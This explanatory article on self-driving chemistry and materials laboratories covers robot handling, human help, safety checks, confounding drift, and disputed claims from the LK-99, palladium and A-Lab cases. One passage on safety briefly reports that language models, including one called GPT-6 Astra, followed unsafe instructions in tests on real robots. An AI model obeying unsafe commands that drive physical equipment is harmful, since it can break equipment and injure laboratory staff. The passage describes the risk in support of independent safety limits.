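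A general-purpose arm can in principle use a chemist's existing instruments, but equipment made for human hands is hard for it to operate. Bai and colleagues had an arm load a plate into a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates a mixture into its components. A person opens its drawer by pressing the front to release a catch and then pulling. The researchers fitted magnets to the drawer and the gripper, but the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open. The agent then found that it could hook one finger of the gripper behind the drawer's front panel. The plate had to go into a holder with as little as 0.19 millimetres to spare on each side, and the gripper could open only slightly to release it without hitting the panel. The final routine had 32 actions and relied on the magnets, custom plate holders and printed markers on the instrument, so the equipment still needed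 some adapting.

The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly says that a laboratory may be well integrated but able to do only a few physical tasks, or dexterous but hard to connect to an AI agent.

### Why matter resists automation

Pouring water is easy for a person, but a robot in Beijing needed 40 practice attempts to do it well. In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pour liquid from a test tube onto a balance. Some liquid keeps falling after the arm starts to tilt the tube back, so the arm has to stop early, and how early depends on the liquid and the amount. With a target of 20 grams of water, a controller with fixed settings missed by 0.5 grams on average, and one that people had tuned by hand missed by 0.13 grams. After its practice, LabEvolver missed by 0.08 grams.

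The system then found separate settings for water, sugar solution and olive oil at targets from 10 to 40 grams, and 41 of 43 test pours were within 0.2 grams of the target. That is accurate enough for filling a beaker but not for the quantum-dot plate, where the whole dose of thiourea in a well weighed at most about 0.12 grams. Laboratories that work with small volumes therefore use pipettes, although thick liquids are difficult to pipette because they cling to the tip.

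Powders are harder to handle because they stick to spoons, clump in damp air, and may stay stuck and then fall all at once. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia describe a robot that learned to weigh many different powders through reinforcement learning under randomly varied training conditions. They also point to recent work on using cameras to detect transparent glassware, which is common in laboratories.

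In Bai and colleagues' work, some devices failed without sending an error message, so the agent could not tell failure from success. The robot arm could fit a plate into a tight holder only after it had a force sensor, because cameras could not show whether the plate was touching the edge. A chemist would feel a plate catch and notice a spill without having planned to check for either.

Factories can automate delicate work because they repeat the same movements for years, which makes it worth spending months on getting each one right. But a laboratory changes its procedure whenever the question changes, and may need a step for only a few plates. Moving one instrument can break a routine that relies on exact positions. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia conclude that most laboratory robots still follow scripts tied to a fixed layout, with little ability to perceive what is happening or recover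 from errors. Lab Manager's *Multi-Agent AI Could Coordinate Future Autonomous Materials Labs* describes most current systems as customised for narrow campaigns with a few tools.

### What people still do

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which mixes and heats powders to make new materials, runs through the night without anyone in the room. (Whether it made all the new materials it reported in 2023 is disputed.) When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots cannot always restart it. According to Scientific American, a sleeping graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Some jams may be fixable that way, but someone has to come in to refill an empty container. People have also had to adapt the machines. Early on, the team attached a fake finger to one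 instrument so that the robots could start it.

The Toronto run also depended on people. Researchers prepared the solutions in fume hoods, moved them into a supply plate with hand-held pipettes and put the plate on the robot. They told the agent which solution was where and which tips were available, and they approved its plan. The 236 commands and 19 stages began only after that. On the flow platform, an operator had to specify how deep a needle should go, because the agent could not work it out from the cameras. Software agents that disagreed sometimes kept sending each other messages until a person intervened.

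Bai and colleagues do not count how many steps needed human help. They say the next step is to measure whether their approach reduces engineering work and human help, so the system's main promised benefit is still untested.

### Attempts to reduce the work

*Self-Building Labs* introduces an agent that creates abilities the laboratory lacks. It uses photographs and equipment manuals to build a digital twin, a three-dimensional computer model of the room in which it can plan the robot arm's movements and check for collisions. It then tries the movements on the real arm, using cameras and force readings to correct them. Once a routine works repeatedly, the agent saves it as an ordinary program, because stopping to reason about every movement proved too slow for the chemistry. The program then runs without the language model unless something unexpected happens.

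In another demonstration, a stirring device had no holder for its vials, so the agent designed one and sent it to a 3D printer. One robot arm took the holder off the printer and pressed it into place, then a second arm passed the first a vial to put in the holder. Two further demonstrations took place only in simulation. In one, a mobile robot carried vials between two workstations, and the other covered a whole building.

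LabEvolver learns from its own runs without retraining the language model. After each run, it writes down what worked, then looks up the relevant notes before the next run. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the arm bring a solution to pH 5. Three language models using a standard agent method averaged 5.7 additions of liquid and 26 minutes. With LabEvolver, the same models averaged 2.3 additions and 13 minutes. All three were faster with LabEvolver, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's table has only one result for each combination of model and method.

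LabEvolver's main results include the number of actions its safety checks blocked, but not how often people helped. Wang and colleagues say that people still write the basic skills and safety rules, which could limit how well the system handles unfamiliar operations or new kinds of failure. For comparison, *AgentChemist* (2026) reports up to eight hours of continuous work without human help on two routine tasks, titration (adding one solution to another until a reaction is complete) and weighing solids.

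To shorten its weeks of preparation, PNNL built AutoLabs, which turns a request in plain English into a file for the Big Kahuna robot. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) describe how one language-model agent assigns work to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add heating and stirring, and write out the steps. Each step has a fixed form, such as adding a named chemical to a named plate. The system checks the steps for mistakes, and then ordinary code translates them into the robot's file, because code reliably gets a rigid format right. A person reviews the steps before the robot runs them.

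The team tested 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments, ten times each. One experiment called for small amounts of a liquid that the robot would dispense as a 1% solution. The weaker model, GPT-4o, treated the solution as if it were pure. For a 500-microlitre sample with 0.2% of the liquid, that mistake means adding 1 microlitre of solution instead of 100. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, cut the errors in amounts on that experiment by more than 80%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

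In the 2025 preprint, Panapitiya and colleagues had three data scientists and software engineers answer the system's questions. On the easier experiments, their answers led to worse plans than a script that told the AI to use its best judgement. An expert on Big Kahuna improved most of the plans but still missed several errors, including omitted stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate.

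Panapitiya told PNNL that AutoLabs had translated all five experiments successfully. However, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the robot fully carried out only two. Both can be true, since a file can load correctly and still describe an experiment the robot cannot finish. The files for the first four experiments always loaded, and the fifth occasionally had problems. PNNL gives no figure for how much time AutoLabs saves compared with the original weeks.

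### When an error becomes a physical act

A collision or a dangerous mixture can cause the broken equipment and injuries that King warned of. Fixed limits are the simplest protection against collisions. The robot arm in Toronto had a maximum speed and stopped when it sensed unexpected force. Bai and colleagues simulated a gripper pressing on a drawer that was in its way. After one second, the force was 7 newtons with an automatic stop and 20 without one. Limits like these have to work independently of the language model, because it may follow unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra and other models did so in tests on real robots that Bai and colleagues cite.

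Before the arm moves, LabEvolver checks that each action is a valid command, makes sense at that point in the experiment, and is physically possible. For example, it would block an attempt to pick up the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. In one run without the notes from earlier runs, the checks blocked 15 proposed actions.

Dangerous mixtures are harder to prevent, because a collision check accounts for the shapes of the bottles but not their contents. Two liquids can each be safe to handle and still release heat or toxic gas together. A laboratory can reduce this risk by allowing only listed chemicals and combinations, limiting the amounts so that a mistake does less harm, and requiring a person to approve anything outside the list. Some ordinary errors are also safety errors. AutoLabs has instructions to cap vials of solvents that evaporate easily, yet its expert reviewer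 overlooked caps that were on the wrong plate.

Bai and colleagues found that their agents worked too fast for people to inspect continuously, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard than it sounds. They would rather have software do the routine checks and refer only unresolved questions to a person, with enough background to decide. This seems sensible, though it depends on the software recognising which questions are unresolved.

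Cloud laboratories, such as the one Ginkgo now runs, add the risk of deliberate misuse. Someone might use one to carry out harmful work that they lack the skill or equipment to do themselves. A provider can guard against this by verifying customers' identities, screening orders for dangerous materials and procedures, having a specialist review doubtful orders, and keeping records. It also needs to review each customer's orders together, because someone could split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless.

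Officials at the US National Science Foundation are trying to set the rules that a national network of self-driving laboratories would need. Scientific American's list of those rules covers hardware, software, data and storage, but not the screening of orders.

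## How do confounding variables mislead an automated laboratory?

Even when a robot carries out every step as planned, the result can be misleading, because something besides the variable under test may have changed. King uses the textbook example of a new fertiliser. If the treated plants grow in one type of soil and the untreated plants in another, nobody can tell how much of the difference in growth comes from the fertiliser and how much from the soil. The soil is a confounding variable because it changes along with the fertiliser and also affects growth, so people can easily mistake its effect for the fertiliser's.

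Confounding is especially likely in data collected without a controlled experiment. Suppose a chemist's old notebooks show higher yields with catalyst X than with catalyst Y. X may be better, or the chemist may have used X for the easy reactions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make this point with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Observed data sit on its lowest rung and establish only correlations, unless the analyst adds assumptions, such as that the notebooks record everything that influenced the choice of catalyst. A chemist who runs new experiments needs fewer assumptions, because she can choose the catalyst for each reaction independently of how easy the reaction is.

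Setting the variable yourself is not enough to prevent confounding. The person who put all the fertiliser on one type of soil did set it. The choice must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the result, and a coin toss achieves that well. A closed loop chooses based on earlier results rather than at random, so it may lack this protection.

### Two equal catalysts and a fading detector

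Suppose X and Y both give a yield of 50. The detector is accurate for the first run, and then its readings drop by another 0.5 points with each run. If X fills runs 1 to 10, its readings fall from 50 to 45.5 and average 47.75. Y fills runs 11 to 20, and its readings fall from 45 to 40.5 and average 42.75. X therefore seems 5 points better.

The ten replicates of each catalyst make the false result look reliable. A standard significance test on these 20 readings gives a probability of less than one in a million that chance alone would produce such a gap. The gap is indeed not due to chance, but the test cannot show whether it comes from a better catalyst or a fading detector.

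Running the same 20 experiments in a different order removes most of the error. The table shows the false gap for five orders. "Typical" means one standard deviation.

| Order of runs | Average gap over many campaigns | Typical gap in one campaign |
|---|---|---|
| All X, then all Y | 5 | 5 |
| X, Y, X, Y and so on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully random | 0 | 1.3 either way |
| Ten pairs, random order within each | 0 | 0.16 either way |
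| X, Y, Y, X, repeated | 0 | 0 |

Strict alternation leaves a gap of 0.5 points because each Y runs one place later than its X. Random order favours neither catalyst on average, but about one in eight random orders gives a gap of more than 2 points. Randomising within pairs is a simple case of blocking, which means grouping runs that share a confounder and comparing the catalysts inside each group. The X, Y, Y, X pattern cancels a steady drift exactly, but it leaves an error if the detector fades at an increasing rate.

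Real instruments can drift faster than this. *Domain Knowledge Guided Bayesian Optimization For Autonomous Alignment Of Complex Scientific Instruments* (2026) describes an X-ray instrument whose measured beam position drifted by about 300 nanometres a minute, with random scatter of 108 nanometres around that trend. After 22 seconds, the drift was larger than the scatter.

### What a closed loop adds

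Suppose an algorithm takes over after run 20. It has ten readings for each catalyst and X looks clearly better, so it drops Y and uses the remaining runs to test X at different temperatures. On run 21 the detector reads 40 even if the new temperature makes no difference, so the software's model records the change as harmful. On run 25 the software tries a temperature that raises the true yield to 55, but the detector is 12 points low by then and reads 43, so the software moves away from the best recipe it has tried.

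The loop would not correct the error. Nothing in it prompts the software to test Y again. Repeating an old recipe with X would reveal the fault, but the software is unlikely to do this because its model already predicts the result with confidence. A person who plotted the first ten readings in order would spot the fading at once, but a standard surrogate model receives only recipes and results, not the time of each run.

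A detector whose readings drifted upward by 0.5 points per run would be harder to suspect. By the 48th run it would add 23.5 points to the reading, and the results would climb steadily, as they would in a successful campaign.

In an ordinary study, the scientist can list all the experiments beforehand and shuffle them, but a closed loop has no such list. Its early runs cover the whole search space and its later runs gather around the recipe that looks best, so anything else that changes during the campaign changes along with the recipe. If a technician opens a new bottle of reagent on Wednesday, and by then the software is testing mostly hot reactions, the effects of the bottle and the temperature are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues list drifting instruments, ageing reagents and variation between lots as normal conditions, and conclude that "nonstationarity is the default", meaning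 that the same recipe will not keep giving the same result. People also change the set-up between rounds, as they did in the GPT-5 study that a later section describes.

A constant instrument error does less damage than one that changes during the campaign. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) simulated closed loops using published data on microfluidics, which moves tiny amounts of liquid through narrow channels. When every measurement was 20% too high or too low, the best loop that kept updating its model needed only about 3.2 measurements to reach its target. A model that had been perfect before the error, but never updated, needed between 5.8 and 7.3. This is reassuring about constant errors, particularly as the test shifted the target by the same 20%. A constant error would also have done no harm in the catalyst example, since it would have lowered X and Y equally.

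### LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and temperatures up to about 400 K (127 °C). Part of the evidence was a sharp drop in electrical resistance as the material cooled. The samples also contained copper sulphide, because one ingredient contains sulphur and another contains copper.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, measured copper sulphide on its own. As it cooled from 385.6 to 381.5 K, its resistivity fell by a factor of about 2,300, from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres, because its crystal structure changed. A superconductor's resistivity would have fallen to zero, but copper sulphide's did not. The temperature of the transition also differed by about 13 K between cooling and warming, which is typical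 of this kind of structural change but not of a superconducting transition.

In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) made one LK-99 sample, as a control, by a different route that left no copper sulphide in it. This sample was an extremely good insulator and showed none of the magnetic and electrical anomalies, whereas pure copper sulphide did show them.

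A sample made by another route might differ in other ways. However, *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) compared LK-99 before and after the copper sulphide was washed out, and the jump in resistance near 384 K disappeared after washing. All three controls support the same explanation, so another is unlikely.

A self-driving laboratory that searched for a sharp drop in resistance could easily have made the same mistake. It would have given copper sulphide a high score and might then have moved towards recipes that make more of it. Anyone using robots to search for superconductors, as Periodic Labs plans to do, needs a score that also requires zero resistance and the expulsion of magnetic fields.

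### The "metal-free" coupling

The Suzuki reaction joins two ring-shaped pieces of molecule and is widely used to make drugs. It nearly always needs palladium, which is expensive and toxic. In 2021 a Chinese team reported that the reaction could run without any metal, using an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic molecule, instead. The team had used palladium to make the amine, so it checked for leftover palladium. The amine still worked after treatment with a substance that captures palladium, and a sensitive analysis found less than one part per billion of the metal.

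In *Identifying palladium culprits in amine catalysis* (2021), Avanthay, Bedford and colleagues repeated the work at three universities and the company Merck. The published recipe worked, with yields as high as 99%. When they made the same amine using copper or iron instead of palladium, it did nothing. One group tested unlabelled samples so that expectations could not affect the outcome. The amine made with palladium gave a 98% yield and the one made with copper gave no product.

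The palladium had survived in a compound too tough for the original analysis to dissolve properly. With harsher treatment, Avanthay and colleagues found 7,500 micrograms of palladium per gram (0.75% by weight), nearly half the amount used to make the amine. The journal retracted the original paper in December 2021.

The most obvious control, a vial with everything except the amine catalyst, would not have exposed the palladium contamination. Leaving out the amine also left out the palladium, so the vial would have yielded nothing and the amine would have looked like the cause. Replicates from the same bottle would also have agreed with one another. Only making the amine by a different route separated it from its impurity. The original paper had included a calculated mechanism for the metal-free reaction, but Avanthay and colleagues did a brief calculation and found that a key intermediate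 would react with a neighbouring group in the same molecule and fall apart.

Unlisted impurities can mislead a robotic catalyst search because the software assumes a bottle contains only what its label lists. A surprising catalyst is worth retesting with a sample from another supplier, or one made by a different method, before anyone accepts the result.

### Edges, lots and tips

In biology, common confounders include a sample's position on the plate and the lot its reagents came from. A 96-well plate has 36 wells around the edge, and they lose water faster than the inner wells, so their contents become more concentrated. If a robot fills the plate row by row, the first 12 recipes all sit at the edge, while only two of the next 12 do. A loop that tested 12 random recipes first and 12 chosen ones next would therefore be comparing edge wells with inner wells. To control for position, a lab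 can put the same sample in both kinds of well. To control for a new reagent lot, it can run the same reference sample with the old lot and the new one.

Sometimes the control itself is faulty. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Biologists also run a control reaction that contains everything except the DNA sample, so if it produces DNA, something is contaminated. A robot that uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control carries DNA into the control and ruins it.

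Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, collected 24 programs for a widely used low-cost pipetting robot and planted errors like this in 13 of them. The other 11 were supposed to be correct, and most came from the manufacturer's own tutorials and library, but two of the 11 reused tips wrongly. This evidence is weaker than the LK-99 and palladium cases, because the researchers found the faults by checking code and not by tracing a false discovery, but it still shows how easily such errors get into routine work.

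One system checks a program against 22 rules before the run and then watches the pipette with a camera. In live tests it caught a missing tip five times out of five. It caught wells that received too little liquid in three of five tests with red dye, three of five with yellow dye, and none of five with water. A slower setting that sent every well to a vision-language model caught all the dye failures but only one of the five with water. If a robot dispensed too little of a clear liquid, the software that plans experiments would therefore probably treat the result as valid for that recipe and base later choices on it.

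### What the remedies cost

Randomising the order needs no extra runs, but it can take time, since switching catalysts may mean cleaning a reactor. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises engineers not to run one method all morning and another all afternoon, and to analyse the differences within each block of runs. The advice applies equally well to chemistry. A Latin square design handles two sources of variation at once, such as the row and column of a plate. To compare four catalysts, it uses 16 wells in a four-by-four square, with each catalyst once in every row and column.

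In a closed loop, the laboratory can shuffle the order and positions of experiments only within each batch, which doesn't correct for differences between batches. One solution is to repeat a few old recipes in every new batch. Repeating two recipes in each batch of 12 uses a sixth of the runs.

Reference samples are probably the most useful safeguard for the effort they take. If one run in every ten had measured a reference sample, the fading detector would have read 50, 45 and 40 on an unchanged sample, and the fault would have been obvious. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand how large a shift will trigger action. If one occurs, the laboratory should pause the search, set aside every result since the last good check, recalibrate, and measure the references again. These checks take up a tenth of the runs, and each fault can mean setting aside up to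 nine more. The review also warns that drift has to be detected by measurement, because an optimiser can be confident and wrong.

Halving the random error takes four times as many runs, but without replicates a search tends to pick recipes whose readings were high by chance. If 20 recipes are equally good and the readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best reading will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The laboratory can avoid this error by testing the winner again with new samples and ignoring the reading that made it the winner. A second reading of the same vial measures only the instrument's variation, while a second vial made from scratch also includes variation in the preparation. Spreading the replicates over the campaign also makes it possible to detect drift, which is easy to miss when they are run back to back.

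A crude remedy for edge effects is to fill the outer wells with water instead of samples, which uses up 36 of the 96 wells.

Recording more information requires no extra runs. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* recommends that laboratories publish timestamps, calibration records and raw data alongside their results. With timestamps, anyone could have found the fading detector afterwards, and lot numbers can help them find a bad bottle.

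### Models that allow for drift

With timestamps, the software can model each reading as the effect of the recipe plus a drift that grows with every run. Fitted to the 20 catalyst runs, this model would give a drift of −0.5 per run and no difference between X and Y. It can separate drift from the catalysts' effects because each catalyst ran many times while the detector faded. If the software had tried each temperature once, moving steadily from 40 °C to 80 °C, temperature and time would have risen together and no model could have separated their effects. The software therefore still needs to repeat recipes at different times, even with a drift term.

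*TOBYQA* (2026) presents an optimiser with a term that corrects for drift. If the drift is steady, its speed does not affect the optimiser's estimate of which direction improves the result. If the drift speeds up or slows down, an error remains, and its upper limit grows with the square of the time the data span. The optimiser solved fewer of the 65 benchmark problems without the drift correction. Those problems were computed, so they do not test whether laboratory drift is smooth enough for the method.

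Another approach is to discard old results. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) does this for X-ray optics, keeping only a fixed number of the latest measurements in the model. This suits a machine that needs constant retuning, but would be wasteful in a search for a new catalyst, because each discarded result took an experiment to obtain.

Some laboratories wait for the drift to settle. In nanoindentation, a machine presses a tiny tip into a surface and calculates the hardness from the depth. *Accelerated Materials Discovery through Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization of Real-World Indentation Workflows* (2025) points out that drift pushes the measured depth in one direction, so it biases the hardness rather than just adding noise. The usual remedy is to hold the tip still for a fixed 80 seconds. Adjusting the wait to the measured drift saved time without losing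 accuracy, though it saved least when the drift was high.

### Constant hands and constant errors

Robots remove some confounders. A robot does not get tired in the afternoon or handle a favourite sample more carefully. Its instructions must also be exact. King quotes a yeast recipe that says to shake the culture "overnight", which could mean 12 or 24 hours, without giving a speed. A robot's program must specify both the duration and the speed, so anyone can later read what the laboratory intended.

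A robot's actions may still differ from its program's commands. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* gives an invented example in which a pipette set to deliver 200 microlitres delivers only 188 half the time, and the reaction works only with 200. The log shows the same command every time, so the recipe seems to work at random. Weighing each dose would reveal the cause. King notes that "a robot can repeat a systematic error with exceptional precision". If the pipette delivered 188 every time, the results would agree with one another, but a recipe developed with it would fail in any laboratory with an accurate pipette.

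For this reason King separates repeatable results, which recur with the same equipment and method, from reproducible ones, which hold when the operator, instrument or laboratory changes. Most of the evidence from self-driving laboratories shows only repeatability. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports that a laboratory making gold nanoparticles got broadly the same result when it repeated its 41st experiment, but the paper leaves tests on different hardware for later. The robot Eve went further, retesting statements from published cancer research with two teams and breast-cancer cell lines. It found significant evidence that 43 statements were repeatable and that 22 were reproducible or robust to changed conditions.

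A second laboratory is the most expensive check because it must calibrate its own equipment and run the experiments again. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* advises fixing in advance how close the two results must be to count as agreement. Agreement can still mislead when the laboratories share a source of error. Several laboratories reproduced the "metal-free" coupling because they all followed a recipe that left palladium in the amine, and Habamahoro and colleagues reproduced most of the LK-99 anomalies because their samples also contained copper sulphide. King warns that a shared software defect could likewise give several automated laboratories the same false result. A second laboratory is therefore a better check if it uses different software and suppliers and makes the key material by a different route.

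## How does a robotic laboratory know what it has made?

A laboratory that makes solids can be wrong about what it has made, because two different crystals can come out of a furnace as pale powders that look the same. Each sample therefore has to be measured, and in an autonomous laboratory software interprets the measurement.

The best-known dispute over such an interpretation concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose robots mix and heat powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that it had made no new materials. The journal Nature published a correction in January 2026, and the first paper's title now has "inorganic"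 in place of "novel".

### From computed crystals to powders

The team searched the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, for compounds of at least three elements that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so. They excluded compounds listed in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main database of crystals known from experiment, and compositions that appeared in a handbook or a collection of published recipes. They also excluded compounds that would react with air. From the rest, they picked 58 targets whose ingredients were easy to get.

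For each target, a machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes, mostly by reusing the ingredients of the most similar known compound. A second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted it as a success and stopped trying recipes for that target.

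Otherwise an active-learning algorithm took over. It assumed that solids usually react in pairs, and it recorded which pairs had reacted and what they had formed. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, the first four recipes gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C the same ingredients all turned into calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. Turning those two into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The algorithm tried two new combinations of ingredients, and one formed a different intermediate, from which the last step releases 77 millielectronvolts per atom. At 1,000 °C that recipe gave a 75% yield of the target.

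Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced. Most successes came from the literature-based recipes without active learning, though most recipes failed.

### How software reads a diffraction pattern

A crystal contains stacks of evenly spaced planes of atoms. X-rays reflect strongly from a stack only at angles where the waves from successive planes are in step, and the first such angle satisfies

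λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength and d is the distance between planes. Instruments report 2θ, the angle by which the beam turns. With the usual copper X-rays (λ = 1.541 ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre), planes 4.203 ångströms apart can give a peak at 21.1°. The positions of the peaks therefore depend on the crystal's dimensions, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture gives the peaks of all its components on top of one another.

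The A-Lab's software first identified which crystals were in the sample. For each set of elements, the team simulated 200 patterns for every candidate crystal, including the distortions that real samples show, and trained a neural network to recognise the crystals from these patterns. To read a new pattern, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and counted how many versions identified each crystal.

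The next step was Rietveld refinement, in which a program adjusts a model of the sample (the crystal dimensions, the proportion of each component, the size of the grains) until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A person usually supervises this, but in the A-Lab a second AI did, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for reducing the mismatch. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and checked it on three mixtures of two other compounds. That is little preparation for dozens of unfamiliar crystals with up to six elements. The reward was also an imperfect guide, because a model of the wrong crystal can match a pattern closely.

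The team also had no measured patterns for the targets, so it had to simulate them from computed structures. Density functional theory, the standard approximate method used for the database, makes crystals slightly too big. Across 11,519 known structures, the computed volumes were 4.32% too large on average, or about 1.4% in length. An error of that size would move a peak at 43° by about 0.6°, enough to make identification harder. The team trained a model to correct the dimensions, which cut the average error in volume from 4.02% to 1.78% on structures not used in training.

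Computed crystal structures still have an error of about 0.6% in length, while pure magnesium oxide and pure nickel oxide, which have the same structure, differ by only 1%. Software that compares measurements with a computed structure has to accept peaks that are slightly out of place, so it can easily accept a closely related compound as the target.

### Two metals on one site

The computed databases assign every atom a definite site. In real oxides, similar metals often share the same kind of site at random, which is called compositional disorder. Magnesium and nickel do this in their mixed oxides, which chemists can make with any proportion of the two metals. The ordered and disordered forms can have the same formula and nearly the same dimensions but differ in properties such as magnetism, so a chemist who claims to have made the ordered form has to show that the atoms are in order.

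For one A-Lab target, Mg₃NiO₄, a peak at 21.1° distinguishes the predicted ordered crystal from one in which magnesium and nickel share all the metal sites at random. In the ordered crystal, planes containing equal numbers of magnesium and nickel atoms alternate with planes whose only metal is magnesium. Planes of the same kind are about 4.2 ångströms apart, with one of the other kind halfway between. At 21.1° the waves from the two kinds of plane are exactly out of step, but they cancel only partly because the planes differ, leaving a peak. In the disordered crystal, every plane is the same on average, so the waves cancel completely and there is no peak.

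Leeman and colleagues found no peak at 21.1° in the A-Lab's pattern. The measured spacing was also about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide to that of nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom to every three magnesium atoms. The sample therefore had the intended composition, but it was a material that chemists had studied for decades.

Often the diffraction pattern cannot show whether two metals in a compound are ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the height of an ordering peak grows roughly with the square of the difference in electrons between the two metals. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, while tin has 50 and antimony 51. Other things being equal, an ordering peak for tin and antimony would be some 250 times weaker than one for nickel and magnesium, and would be lost in the noise. The A-Lab reported a new ordered compound of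 lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, along with four related compounds, but chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986.

A robotic laboratory can also mistake a mixture of known substances for a new compound. The A-Lab reported a new barium zirconium tin oxide, but its model left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were leftover ingredients, and the other two were barium compounds that made up 44% and 21% of the sample.

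### The critique

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 compounds, which were the A-Lab's 41 and two more that the team had made by regrinding or reheating samples by hand. Of these, 36 had a yield above 50%, and the critics sorted their problems into four overlapping types:

- In 18, the fit to the measured pattern was so poor that it proved nothing.
- In 8, the team had swapped the predicted crystal for another version, usually a disordered one, when the prediction did not fit.
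- In 24, there was no evidence that the metals were in order, and a disordered version was already known.
- In 3, the compound itself was already in the literature.

They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of the 43 as predicted, though two of those had poor fits. They found the third convincing: CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that active learning had rescued. All three had appeared in publications between 2021 and 2023. However, mineralogists described CaFe₂P₂O₉ as a new natural mineral, crocobelonite, only after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, so predicting and making it was a real success for the method.

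The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, without the instrument's settings, and they did not claim that their own fits were definitive. For many compounds, they argue that a known material fits the evidence as well as the target does, which does not prove that the target was absent. They also pointed out that the predicted ordered compounds might still exist, and that a different recipe might produce them.

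### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to an early version of the criticism on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented more data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the software but not of a claim of discovery, which needs the best analysis available, whether by a person or by software.

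Two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had re-analysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers had checked the new analysis. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other 4 inconclusive, because X-ray diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. They removed one compound, a zinc chromium iron oxide, because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

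| | Original paper, 2023 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets made | 41 of 58 | 3 of 58 | 36 of 57, and 4 inconclusive |
| What counts as made | Software finds the target | Evidence favours the predicted crystal over known ones | The target or a partly disordered version of it |
| New to science | Claimed | None | No longer claimed |

The counts of 3 and 36 conflict less than they seem to, because much of the difference comes from the middle row, where the corrected paper counts a disordered version of the target as a success. For the lead, tin and antimony oxide, both sides can agree that the sample contains a disordered crystal of roughly the right composition, which the critics call a known pigment relative and the corrected paper calls the target.

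Researchers still disagree about the mixtures. Szymanski and colleagues state in the corrected paper that each of the 36 patterns fits well only if the target is included, but the critics offered fits without it for several. For example, they interpreted a reported potassium titanium chromium phosphate as a known potassium titanium phosphate plus chromium oxide. Even if the A-Lab made this target, it was not new, because the corrected supplement cites a 2002 paper in which a chemist grew crystals of it.

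The critics were right about novelty. The explanation that readers misunderstood is hard to accept, because the original paper also said that, to the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of the 42 remaining compounds. Those 42 include the four inconclusive compounds and the two made with human help. For the other four of the 42, the critics had found either that the fit was meaningless or that a known compound was equally likely. Notation was probably part of the problem, because a search for Mg₃NiO₄ can easily miss a paper that writes the same composition as Ni₀.₂₅Mg₀.₇₅O.

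The A-Lab team was right that the laboratory worked as a machine for making powders. It chose ingredients for compounds absent from its training data, ran 353 experiments by the corrected count, and often produced material with the right composition and basic structure. These results are useful, but they are weaker support for the paper's other conclusion, that computed stability identifies compounds people can make. The stability calculations were for ordered crystals, so making disordered versions does not confirm them.

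### MatterGen's test compound

A similar dispute arose over MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. In January 2025 its developers, Zeni and colleagues, published one experimental test. MatterGen had proposed an ordered tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, that would be hard to compress. The team made a sample and reported that it was a disordered version with the same proportions of elements.

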